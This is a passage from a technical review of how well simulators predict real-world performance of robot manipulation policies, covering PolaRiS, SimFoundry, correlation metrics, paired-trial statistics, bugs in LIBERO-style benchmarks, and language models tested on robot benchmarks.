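where R and t are the rotation and shift of that part at joint angles q. Users need to scan each type of robot only once.

Cups and other small objects are tedious to scan completely, so the user photographs them and TRELLIS, a model that generates three-dimensional objects from images, produces the full shape. TRELLIS infers any side that the photographs don't show, so the underside of a simulated cup may not match the real one.

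Finally, the user places the robot and the objects in the room and defines what counts as success. Contact settings stay at the simulator's defaults, and each object's mass follows from a default density unless the user enters a better value. Building a new scene typically takes less than an hour, including less than 20 minutes of a person's work.

### Getting the policy used to simulated images

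These scenes look convincing to a person, but they did not give reliable rankings of policies trained only on real images. To find the cause, Jain and colleagues combined real and simulated parts in the same rollout, as they describe in an appendix. In one experiment, the policy saw real images while the real arm copied the movements of the simulated arm, and performance did not drop. In the other, the policy saw simulated images while the simulated arm copied the real one, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

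They concluded that the images were the main problem. However, the experiment with simulated images also used simulated objects, while the other experiment used real objects, so unrealistic contact could account for part of the drop.

One remedy is co-training, in which each policy trains for 1,000 more steps before the test on a mixture of 90% real recordings and 10% simulated ones. The simulated recordings are about 350 demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Because these scenes share no objects or tasks with the test scenes, the policy can get used to rendered images without practising the test itself.

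### How well PolaRiS predicted real results

Jain and colleagues rebuilt six real scenes, each with one task, such as stacking blocks on a tray or moving a latte cup onto a cutting board. They tested five VLAs on DROID, a widely used setup with a Franka arm, a wrist camera and a second camera. They ran each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated version, for a total of 600 real rollouts. People scored progress in the real rollouts using the same rules that the simulator applied automatically.

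Jain and colleagues reported an average r of 0.9 in the first version of their paper, from December 2025, and 0.83 in the final version, from the 2026 conference Robotics: Science and Systems. For the final version, they also resampled the rollouts many times to estimate uncertainty. This may explain the lower figure, because resampling adds noise, which tends to lower a correlation. Without resampling, r was 0.81 in the worst of the six scenes.

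PolaRiS scores also correlated closely with real-world scores from RoboArena (r = 0.98), but the comparison covered only four policies, and RoboArena includes soft objects and complicated contact that the six scenes leave out. Scores from the LIBERO benchmark and from a learned video model called Ctrl-World predicted the real ranking less well.

Jain and colleagues then varied parts of the method:

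- Co-training on the test scenes themselves gave about the same correlation as co-training on unrelated ones. A tester can therefore add a new kitchen without recording any demonstrations in it.
- A few hundred steps of co-training already improved the correlation considerably, but too many steps lowered it again.
- Simpler graphics, even without textures, still gave fairly good correlations after co-training. Splats gave the best.
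- Random changes of up to 20% in the objects' mass and friction, and up to 10% in the strength of the arm's control, lowered every policy's score. The correlation stayed at 0.76 or above.

Default values for mass and friction are probably good enough for finding out which of two policies is better, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a policy will drop a cup, since changing them shifted the scores.

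### Is it still the same policy?

Co-training changes the network's weights, so the policy tested in the simulator is not the one that will run on the real robot. A sceptic could therefore say that PolaRiS measures how well a policy adapts to simulated images.

Jain and colleagues reply that all their real rollouts used the original policies, so the correlations show that a co-trained copy's score predicts the unmodified policy's real performance. They argue that the two networks need not be identical as long as a fixed procedure turns one into the other. Every policy gets the same extra data and number of steps.

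This is a good answer when the aim is to rank policies, because the real trials test the whole procedure, including the co-training. But co-training may not help all policies equally. One of the five, built on the vision-language model PaliGemma, transferred to the simulator less well than the others. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because it started without any training on robot data. The simulator could underrate a new policy with an unusual design in the same way, and only real trials would reveal the error.

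The objection is stronger when someone has to approve a single policy for use. Extra training could remove a fault that the deployed policy still has, or introduce a new one. It also requires access to the network's weights, which the buyer of a commercial robot may not have.

### Automating more of the work

PolaRiS still needs a person to photograph objects and arrange the scene. *GSWorld* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automates the alignment between scan and simulator. A printed marker sets the scale, and an algorithm shifts and turns the simulated robot until its surface fits the scanned one. *GSWorld* also stores splats and the shapes needed for physics in a common file format, and provides three robots and more than 40 objects in that format.

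Jiang and colleagues tested two policies trained only on real demonstrations, with 10 real and 25 simulated trials on each of four tasks. With partial successes counted as half, ACT, an imitation-learning policy, averaged 50% in reality and 41% in simulation, while the VLA π0 averaged 55% and 43.5%. Both policies scored lower in simulation on every task. Policies trained in a simulator usually score higher in simulation than in reality, so whether a simulator underestimates or overestimates a policy seems to depend partly on where the policy was trained.

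*REALM* (2025) automates changes to a scene to test how a policy copes when one condition differs. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues tuned the simulated robot's control to match a real DROID arm and provided 15 kinds of change. The benchmark has eight pick-and-place tasks and two with cabinet drawers, and it needs no co-training. Three VLAs did noticeably worse under most of the changes, though most did not fail completely. Generalising across skills and objects was hardest, even in cases that are over-represented in the training data.

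*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a scene from a single 360-degree photograph. A generative model turns the photograph into splats and a mesh. Software then finds the largest flat work surface and smooths it until its height varies by no more than a centimetre. The system rebuilds rigid objects from images, but for cloth and objects with moving parts it uses similar ones from a library. It can also join several rooms into a house.

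WorldComposer also produces "digital cousins", variations on a scene that keep whatever the task requires. For example, a language model writes instructions for changing the room's style, lighting and layout. Lu and colleagues report a strong correlation between simulated and real results for four policies. Cousins are useful for testing whether a policy copes with variety, but its average success rate across them does not estimate its success rate in the real scene they are based on.

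*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates nearly the whole process, starting from one ordinary video. A vision-language model lists the objects in a frame. Software then cuts out one object at a time, filling in the picture behind it, until only the background remains. Other models turn each cut-out into a 3D shape, estimate its position, and add joints to drawers and cabinet doors. The vision-language model also assigns each object's mass and friction. A physics engine then separates any objects that overlap.

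This takes about five minutes per object. The automatic scenes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the rebuilt shapes match the real ones. Three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.99.

Ranawaka and colleagues compared simulated and real results for five types of policy on seven tasks, including some with drawers or two arms. The average r was 0.911 and the MMRV 0.018, with no training on simulated images. They used policies as released on the four easier tasks, and fine-tuned policies on 50 real demonstrations per task for the three harder ones. Scoring each stage of a task separately raised the average r from 0.90 to 0.95, because a single difficult stage can hide differences in the others.

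In the same study, the correlation for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower. The researchers ran PolaRiS without co-training, which Jain and colleagues consider essential, so the comparison doesn't show which system is better when each is used as intended. The result does suggest that a rebuilt scene can rank policies well without altering them, which would remove the objection to co-training.

SimFoundry currently handles only tabletop layouts. It also relies on a model to estimate mass and friction from visual input alone, without physical measurements. A video of a closed milk carton, for example, doesn't show whether the carton is full.

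## What does a high correlation between simulated and real success prove?

A high correlation between policies' simulated and real scores, such as SimFoundry's, is evidence that a simulator can rank policies correctly. A developer may also want the simulator to predict each policy's success rate and the outcome of a particular attempt, and to reproduce the reasons for failure, but a high correlation gives little information about whether it can.

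Suppose three policies each try to put a cup in a rack from the same ten starting arrangements, once in simulation and once in reality:

| Policy | Real successes | Simulated successes | Attempts with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 5 |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly and the scores lie on a straight line, so r is 1 and the MMRV is 0. Yet every simulated success rate is 30 percentage points too high. Only 9 of the 30 pairs of attempts end the same way, so tossing a coin would predict single attempts better. The table also doesn't show why attempts fail. If the simulated cup slips out of the gripper but the real robot reaches for the wrong cup, improving the grip won't fix the real failure.

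### How a few policies can produce a high correlation

With few policies, a high r can easily arise by chance. If the real and simulated scores of four policies are unrelated and follow normal distributions, r is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.8 one time in ten.

Yang and colleagues compared four policies' simulated success rates in RoboLab with their real-world ratings in RoboArena. Both ranked the policies in the same order, and the correlation (r) was 0.68. Unrelated scores would produce the same order one time in 24, and an r of 0.68 or more about one time in six. RoboArena's ratings are not success rates, so they can't show whether a real robot would match π0.5's 28.0% success rate on RoboLab's tasks. Yang and colleagues leave a task-by-task comparison to future work.

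A wide range of ability among the policies also raises r. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and simulated rates of 70%, 75%, 60% and 65%. The simulator ranks the two worse policies above the two better ones, and r is −0.6. Adding a broken policy that scores 5% in both settings raises r to 0.94, although the simulator is no better at choosing among the four usable policies.

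The MMRV is less sensitive to this, but it still falls from 0.125 to 0.10, because the broken policy adds a zero to the average. The MMRV also depends on how far apart the policies' real success rates are. If three policies have real success rates of 60%, 65% and 70% and the simulator reverses their order, the MMRV is only 0.08. A low MMRV may mean that the simulator ranks policies well, or just that the policies were too similar for ranking mistakes to raise it much.

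*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested three existing simulators on five recent VLAs, with 1,115 real rollouts on nine tabletop tasks. The researchers changed the images, the objects' positions, the wording of instructions or the objects themselves, and ranked the policies separately under each kind of change. The table gives averages over the changes that each simulator supports.

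| Simulator | Rank correlation | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's developers had reported an r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056 on one robot, with different policies and tasks from those in the new study. In the new study, when only the objects' positions changed, SIMPLER's MMRV was again 0.056, but r was 0.420. Each ranking uses at most 45 real rollouts per policy, so policies of similar ability may be in the wrong order by chance. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a correlation from one set of policies and tasks applies to another.

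### One policy on eight tasks

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) measures correlation across tasks rather than policies. The company rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation, fine-tuned one policy only on real demonstrations, and ran it in both settings. Here r measures whether tasks that are hard for this policy in reality are also hard in simulation, so it is not evidence that the simulator can rank policies.

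On five general tasks, such as putting blocks on matching colours, the correlation (r) between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. It fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were added. The company's headline figure of 0.84 is for progress scores on all eight tasks. In one of the precision tasks, the policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but 0% of simulated ones. After a failed attempt in simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold, a situation unlike any in the policy's training data.

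A policy can also behave differently in simulation and in reality even when its success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. In the recordings X Square Robot presents, the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated one needed ten tries. The simulated robot made repeated attempts in nearly every rollout. A policy that grasped equally well but was worse at retrying might succeed just as often on the real robot and much less often in simulation.

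These differences remained even though the company had adjusted the simulated arm to follow the real arm's path to within millimetres. The company suggests that the simulator, the controller or the rendering may have caused them, but does not separate their effects.

### Five systems on 45 layouts

*SO-101 Bench*, whose simulator ranked five systems correctly, also reports paired results, with one simulated and one real attempt by each system on each of 45 layouts. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives each system's correlation between simulated and real success across layouts, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

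| System | Simulated success | Real success | Same outcome | Correlation across layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 76% | 0.45 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 64% | 0.28 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 56% | 0.20 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 64% | 0.36 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 91% | 0.75 |

Across the five systems, r was 0.90. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.66 to 0.97 for r and 0 to 0.169 for the MMRV. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the limited number of rollouts, but not from the choice of these five systems.

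Simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher than real ones. Subtracting the average error of 21 points would not fix this, because it would predict 35% for GR00T, which achieved 24% in the real world, and less than 4% for MolmoAct2, which achieved 16%.

Much of the error comes from tasks that involve putting objects in a plastic bin. An attempt fails if the bin moves more than half an inch, and the robot moves the real bin more easily because it is much lighter than the simulated one. GR00T succeeded with a single object in 9 of 9 simulated attempts and 3 of 9 real ones.

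High agreement on single attempts can also mislead. MolmoAct2 failed most of the time in both simulation and the real world, so its outcomes would have matched in about 68% of layouts even if the two sets of results had been unrelated. For GR00T, unrelated results would have matched in 47% of layouts, not far below the 56% that *SO-101 Bench* observed.

Even a perfect simulator would not predict the result of every real attempt, because a policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting conditions. Suppose again that a policy succeeds 90% of the time in half of all kitchens and 50% in the other half. If it made one simulated and one real attempt in each kitchen, the two results would agree only 66% of the time, and their correlation would be 0.19. A tester should therefore average many simulated attempts in a particular kitchen to predict the outcome there.

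### Do the failures have the same causes?

In a separate experiment, *SO-101 Bench* compared the failures of two GR00T N1.6 policies, one trained and tested on the real robot and the other in simulation. For tasks that involve moving an object or placing it near others, a person classified each failure as a wrong object, a failed grasp or poor placement. With familiar objects, poor placement accounted for 69% of real failures and 62% of simulated ones. With unfamiliar types of object, wrong objects and failed grasps together accounted for 74% of real failures and 93% of simulated ones.

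These proportions were fairly similar, but the individual failures often differed. In 144 matched episodes where both policies failed, the type of failure was the same in only 47%. The simulator may not be the cause, since the policies had different training data and the objects' positions did not match exactly.

*A Practical Recipe* instead asks which changes to a scene do the most harm. For each policy, it calculates

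sensitivity to a change = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

The best and worst rates are taken across the kinds of change, so the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. On the real robot, scores averaged 1.00 for unfamiliar objects, 0.68 for new positions, 0.24 for new wording and 0.01 for altered images. REALM produced the same order. In VLA-Arena, new positions did the most harm, and unfamiliar objects scored only 0.30. A developer relying on VLA-Arena might collect demonstrations with objects in more positions when the policy mainly needed more kinds of object.

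The formula removes the size of the effect, so a drop of 2 points and a drop of 50 can give the same sensitivity. The formula also doesn't show how a policy fails, for example whether it drops an unfamiliar cup or never reaches for it.

A simulator can rank policies well without realistically reproducing their sensitivities. After the policies were fine-tuned on 20 simulated demonstrations per task, REALM still ranked them reasonably well, but the sensitivities it measured matched reality less closely than without fine-tuning.

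### Correcting a biased simulator with paired trials

A simulator that overestimates success can still help to measure a policy if the tester also runs some of the same scenes on the real robot. Let Y be the real score in a scene and F the simulated score in its copy. The tester runs n scenes in both settings and N more in simulation only, then calculates

estimate = average of F over the N simulated scenes + average of (Y − F) over the n paired scenes

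Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 41 times in simulation (82%) and 32 times in reality (64%). The average difference is −18 points, so the estimate is 62%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. However large the simulator's bias, it cancels out on average, because

E[F] + E[Y − F] = E[Y]

The estimate is only useful if it is also precise. The two averages come from separate scenes, so their variances add up:

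variance = σ_F² / N + (σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F) / n

Here σ_Y² and σ_F² are the variances of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is their correlation across scenes for this one policy. With unlimited simulation, the first term disappears. The n real trials alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/n, so adding the simulator helps only if

ρ > σ_F / (2σ_Y)

If the real and simulated scores have equal variances σ², the estimate from n paired trials has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for n real trials alone. The simulator therefore reduces the variance only if ρ exceeds one half. A correlation of 0.75 halves the variance, so 50 paired trials are as informative as 100 real trials alone. A correlation of zero doubles it, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

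A weighted version avoids this loss by relying less on a poor simulator:

estimate = average of Y over the n pairs + λ × (average of F over the N scenes − average of F over the n pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With unlimited simulation, the best weight is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, and the variance becomes

(1 − ρ²) × σ_Y² / n

Any correlation now helps, though a weak one helps very little. A correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces the number of real trials needed by a quarter, and ρ = 0.2 reduces it by 4%.

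For the systems in *SO-101 Bench*, the plain estimator would be more precise than real trials alone for MolmoAct2 and the language model with Galaxea 0.5, but less precise for the other three. With the best weights, simulation would reduce the number of real trials needed by about 57% for MolmoAct2 but only 4% for GR00T. The r of 0.90 across systems does not show this difference.

Testers have to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, which can make the result look more certain than it is. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method, control variates, using one simulator in place of reality. As they added simulated trials, the method's confidence intervals tended to contain the true average less often than they should.

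### SureSim on a real robot

Badithela and colleagues therefore use the plain estimator in their own method, SureSim, with confidence intervals that are valid even for small numbers of trials. They tested it on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a simulated copy of each from one photograph. For extra simulated trials, they took up to 2,100 objects from an existing library.

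They ran 20 simulated rollouts for every real starting position, shifting the object slightly each time, and averaged the scores to reduce the randomness of single attempts. They also gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Each experiment below used 60 paired evaluations.

| Policy | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences | Real trials saved |
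|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The variances suggest savings of about 48% and 35% in the first two experiments. The actual savings were smaller, partly because intervals with a guarantee for small samples have to allow for the wider range of paired differences, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, while scores lie between 0 and 1. More simulation cannot remove the uncertainty in the paired differences. When the researchers resampled the π0 results to imitate up to 50,000 simulated trials, the intervals barely shrank beyond about 5,000.

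The two π0 experiments used the same policy and simulator, and differed only in whether they included the hardest starting position. Without it, the average real score was 0.983, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. Simulation saved no trials in that experiment. The correlation depends on the range of scenes tested, just as the correlation across policies depends on the range of their ability.

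The guarantee also requires the extra simulated scenes to come from the same distribution as the paired ones, which is doubtful here because the extra objects came from a separate library. With four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the copied objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The correction therefore gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. The library objects were probably a little harder, in which case the estimate describes a different mix of objects from the one used in the real trials. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching simulated copies exists yet.

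### When an old correlation stops applying

A correlation can weaken as policies improve. Once the worst policies are gone, the remaining scores lie closer together and chance affects their order more. Better policies may also fail mainly at delicate contact, and in X2Real the correlation dropped when the company added precision tasks. New policy designs can also react differently to simulated images, as one of the five policies in PolaRiS did.

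A stronger reason for doubt is that policies optimised for a simulator can exploit its errors. In *SO-101 Bench*, the simulated bin is heavy enough that pushing against it while dropping an object in does no harm, but the lighter real bin slides away. Simulated scores could therefore rise while real performance fell, and a correlation measured on policies that don't push the bin would not reveal the problem.

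Developers can take some precautions against overfitting to a test. X Square Robot keeps training and test scenes separate and can generate new combinations of objects, layouts and instructions, while *SO-101 Bench* keeps 37 of its objects private. These measures make it harder for a policy to memorise the test, but a policy that has learned to push against a heavy bin can still benefit from doing so in a new layout with the same bin.

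New paired trials can reveal whether a policy exploits the simulator. The correction from prediction-powered inference works even for a policy that does, as long as the tester measures the differences between simulated and real results on that policy, in scenes not used to train or select it. Differences measured on an older policy are a poor substitute, since the errors in *SO-101 Bench* varied by 22 points between systems on the same layouts. To check the ranking, testers should include recent policies of similar ability, because developers will have to choose between them.

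## Do popular simulated benchmarks still tell good policies from bad?

Most published simulation scores come from fixed benchmarks rather than paired trials. These benchmarks use invented scenes instead of copies of real places, and any laboratory can download and run them. LIBERO, the most popular one, no longer separates good policies from mediocre ones. Altered and newer benchmarks show larger differences between policies, but some of these come from bugs or unequal test conditions.

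### How LIBERO works

LIBERO has 130 tasks for a simulated Franka arm, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Most papers use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Developers fine-tune a policy on the demonstrations, then run it 50 times on each of the same 40 tasks, for 2,000 rollouts in all.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that test rollouts differ from the demonstrations only in small shifts of the objects' starting positions. The instruction, objects, surroundings and rule for success stay the same. Several recent VLAs score 97% or more.

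Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested how far a policy can get by looking up demonstrations. Their program stores about 137,000 moments from the recordings. At each step, it finds the 13 stored moments most similar to the current one, at most one per demonstration, and blends the actions that followed them:

action = Σ α_i × a_i, where α_i = exp(−d_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/τ)

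Here a_i is the action chunk that followed moment i, d_i is how much that moment differs from the current one, and τ sets how much more weight the closest moments get. No part of the program trains on robot data, yet it succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts. When it did not use the instruction, success fell by 27 percentage points.

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did even better with a network of only 90 million parameters that receives a task number instead of the instruction. It scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four suites, within one point of the best published result on all but Long. The researchers trained it separately for each suite and reported the best of several checkpoints, which slightly inflates its scores. Still, a policy can clearly reach a top score without understanding language. On RoboCasa's kitchen tasks,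 the same design scored 18.8%, against a published best of 79.2%.

LIBERO draws its test positions from a narrow range that is too close to the training data. Policies don't seem to have memorised the exact positions, since the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point when Jiang and colleagues drew new ones from the same range.

Many scores are near 100%, so the remaining gaps are also hard to interpret. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported LIBERO results. Jiang and colleagues examined a set of record claims and found that only 19.8% could be shown to be statistically significant from the published averages. The others may be real improvements, but confirming that would require more data than the averages.

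Jain and colleagues compared LIBERO with real trials when they tested PolaRiS. They fine-tuned each policy on a larger, 90-task LIBERO suite and ran 4,500 rollouts per policy. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. With that many rollouts the margin of error is below one point, so chance does not explain the mismatch. A more likely reason is that fine-tuning taught every policy the test tasks, whereas the real trials took place in unfamiliar scenes.

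### What LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO change

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps LIBERO's tasks but varies the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. In its tests, OpenVLA succeeded in only 15.6% of the altered rollouts, and in 0.8% of those with a moved camera. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 69.6% overall but only 31.9% when the robot started in a different pose.

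Newer policies perform much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for its own policy, compared with 98.2% on the original LIBERO. With changed starting poses, the policy scored 96.2%. In November 2026, Grachev and colleagues ran nine public VLAs on both benchmarks, using 420 altered tasks. The table shows five of these VLAs and the lookup program.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
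| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |
| Lookup program | 91.7% | 82.4% |

The first three policies are within half a point of each other on LIBERO but more than 11 points apart on LIBERO-Plus, so the altered version reveals differences between them. But the lookup program beat seven of the nine VLAs on LIBERO-Plus, and its score fell less than any of theirs. A policy can therefore do well on LIBERO-Plus by staying close to the demonstrations, so a good score there is weak evidence that it could do a new task.

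Published LIBERO-Plus scores don't always come from the same test. For example, *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses 1,506 tasks, a 15% sample of the benchmark, with one rollout each. That is enough to compare policies on those tasks, but small differences from scores in other papers may be due to the sample.

LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes, including new object positions and new goals. Zhou and colleagues reported that OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all did very badly when the object positions or the task changed, with many scores at or near zero. In one example, they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the policy picked up the soup even though it was still instructed to fetch the dressing. A policy also carried out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

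Part of the collapse on LIBERO-PRO may come from a software error. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined a version in which the program took the instruction from an old file name. A policy could be told to "turn on the stove" in a task that counted as a success only if the stove was off. After Chen and colleagues corrected this, π0.5's success rate rose from 0.4% to 53.2% on the changed Spatial tasks, but only from 0% to 10.6% on the changed Object tasks. The corrections barely affected the tests with moved objects, where success stayed between about 19% and 51%. The sensitivity to position is therefore real, but a score near zero on changed tasks is not good evidence that a policy ignores language.

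### Bugs in seven benchmarks

Chen and colleagues found this error while investigating why VLAs sometimes scored higher after being modified to run faster. The modifications approximate the model's computations, so they should not make it more capable. The researchers plotted the paths of the objects and the gripper against the region the success rule accepts, then looked for similar faults elsewhere. They found 22 bugs and four design limitations in LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin, RoboCasa, VLABench and RoboDojo.

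Some success rules are stricter than the instruction. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to put a shoe on a mat, but the rule also requires the toe to point in a direction the instruction doesn't specify. Removing this requirement raised the original policy's score from 65% to 74% and put the policy five points ahead of a faster version instead of three behind. Other rules are too lenient. In another RoboTwin task, the robot should pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin, but knocking the bottle off the table also counts as success if it rolls into the right region.

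Faulty starting scenes also distort scores. In one RoboCasa task, the robot must move drinkware from one counter to another, but the program sometimes chose the same counter for both, so the task was complete before the robot moved. Removing these cases lowered π0.5's success rate from 20% to 0%.

Even the version of the physics engine, MuJoCo, can affect LIBERO scores. LIBERO does not specify which version to install, and different versions render slightly different images. On one bowl-lifting task, the same policy succeeded in 62% of rollouts with a newer version and 88% with an older one. A gap that large between two papers' results could come entirely from using different MuJoCo versions.

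Many simulated objects also have implausible masses. A hammer in RoboTwin weighs 1 gram, and a plate in LIBERO weighs about 12 grams. With a 600-gram hammer, success on the hammering task fell from 79% to 27%. Some of this drop reflects a lack of training with the heavier hammer, since the policy had learned with the light one. In a similar task with a fan, retraining with the correct mass raised success from 38% to 53%.

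Several of the ranking changes involve gaps of only a few points, which could be due to chance in a test with about a hundred rollouts. The corrections of 20 points or more are too large to be explained that way. Developers who use these benchmarks should therefore watch some rollouts, especially on tasks where a policy does surprisingly well or badly.

### Language models reach the top of the rankings

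In autumn 2026, general-purpose language models began to match or beat policies built for robots. These models control a robot through a harness, software that sends them camera images and sensor readings and carries out their commands or runs the code they write.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) presents a comparison by RoboColiseum, a simulation platform, on its own tasks. Four language models used the same harness, starting scenes and instructions. According to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, two specialised policies still led the overall ranking in October:

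| System | Type | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Paimon | specialised policy | 77.54 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | specialised policy | 76.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | language model | 76.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | language model | 75.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | language model | 70.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | language model | 66.86 |

The overall scores don't show large differences in particular abilities. Three of the language models beat the specialised policies at following instructions and at spatial reasoning. But on general manipulation, such as pouring and opening doors, the language models scored 39 to 47 and the specialised policies 63 to 66. With dropped frames, a partly covered lens and added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 95.5 to about 18, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept about 76.

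*RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang et al., 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores over 22 robot-task combinations. Like X2Real's correlation across tasks, this does not show that the platform ranks policies correctly.

Newer language models took the lead in November. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) presents the company's own Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and second, ahead of every specialised policy. The ratings work like those in chess:

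odds that A outscores B on a benchmark = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra is rated about 800 points above π0, which led in October 2024, so the odds are about 100 to 1 that it scores higher in a comparison. A policy can still fail most of its attempts while winning nearly every comparison. On real robots in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground estimates that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model use. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts, since a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and $12.

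Playground projects that the best model could complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year if the pace since September continues. If progress instead follows the slower two-year trend, the model could complete about a quarter of them.

Artificial Analysis has also published scores from AA-Robotics-Sim, its own humanoid benchmark. The simulated robot is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, and the ten tasks are:

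- playing a melody on a toy piano, making a chess move and adding on an abacus
- carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine
- fitting a part on a conveyor, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants
- walking to a goal

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7. Every model reached the goal in every episode of the walking task, and no model finished an episode of the laundry task with any laundry in the machine. Those two tasks therefore don't distinguish the models, and the ranking comes from the other eight.

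### Practice, sensors and time to think

These scores come from tests with quite different conditions. In AA-Robotics-Sim, a model gets five practice episodes per task and keeps the notes and code it writes. It then attempts ten scored episodes in new scenes, each starting from a copy of those files, so one mistaken note can harm its performance in all ten. A VLA tested on LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task to learn from. The language models on RoboColiseum received only the standard instructions, while the specialised policies kept their own training and control settings.

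Extra sensor data also helps. On ten RoboColiseum tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time with depth measurements and 80% without them, a difference of one task. Without depth, the average number of movement commands rose from 119 to 158. Removing reports of how far each movement missed its target also lowered success to 80%, and it doubled the number of planning decisions. A VLA that receives only camera images and joint positions gets neither kind of data.

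The effect of thinking time is easier to overlook. A physics simulator advances only when a program steps it, so a tester can pause the scene while a model computes its next action, as LIBERO does. The pause matters little for a VLA such as π0.5, which took about 0.3 seconds per action chunk in Chen and colleagues' measurements. But in four block-fitting runs on RoboColiseum, GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 minutes and 27.5 planning decisions, or more than two minutes per decision.

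If a simulator pauses while the model computes its next action, a cup rolling towards the edge of a counter stops until the model responds, while a real cup would fall. Pausing is reasonable for a task with an abacus, whose beads stay where they are, but it can greatly overstate how well a slow model would handle anything that moves by itself. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the total time for each task, including computation and movement.

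Models also differ in how much computation they are allowed to use. In the RoboColiseum comparison, three models ran at a high reasoning setting, but Gemini 4 Argon ran at medium because it responded too slowly at high. The lower setting may partly explain why it ranked last among the language models. Playground's index combines results from different benchmarks, so such differences can affect its ratings.

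### Robots' Last Exam

Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released on 28 November 2026, consists of complete jobs such as making milk tea or scanning groceries at a till. Its developers tested nine language models on 16 of these workflows, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). With two free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. With a simulated two-armed robot, whose joints limit where the grippers can go, none of the nine models completed any.

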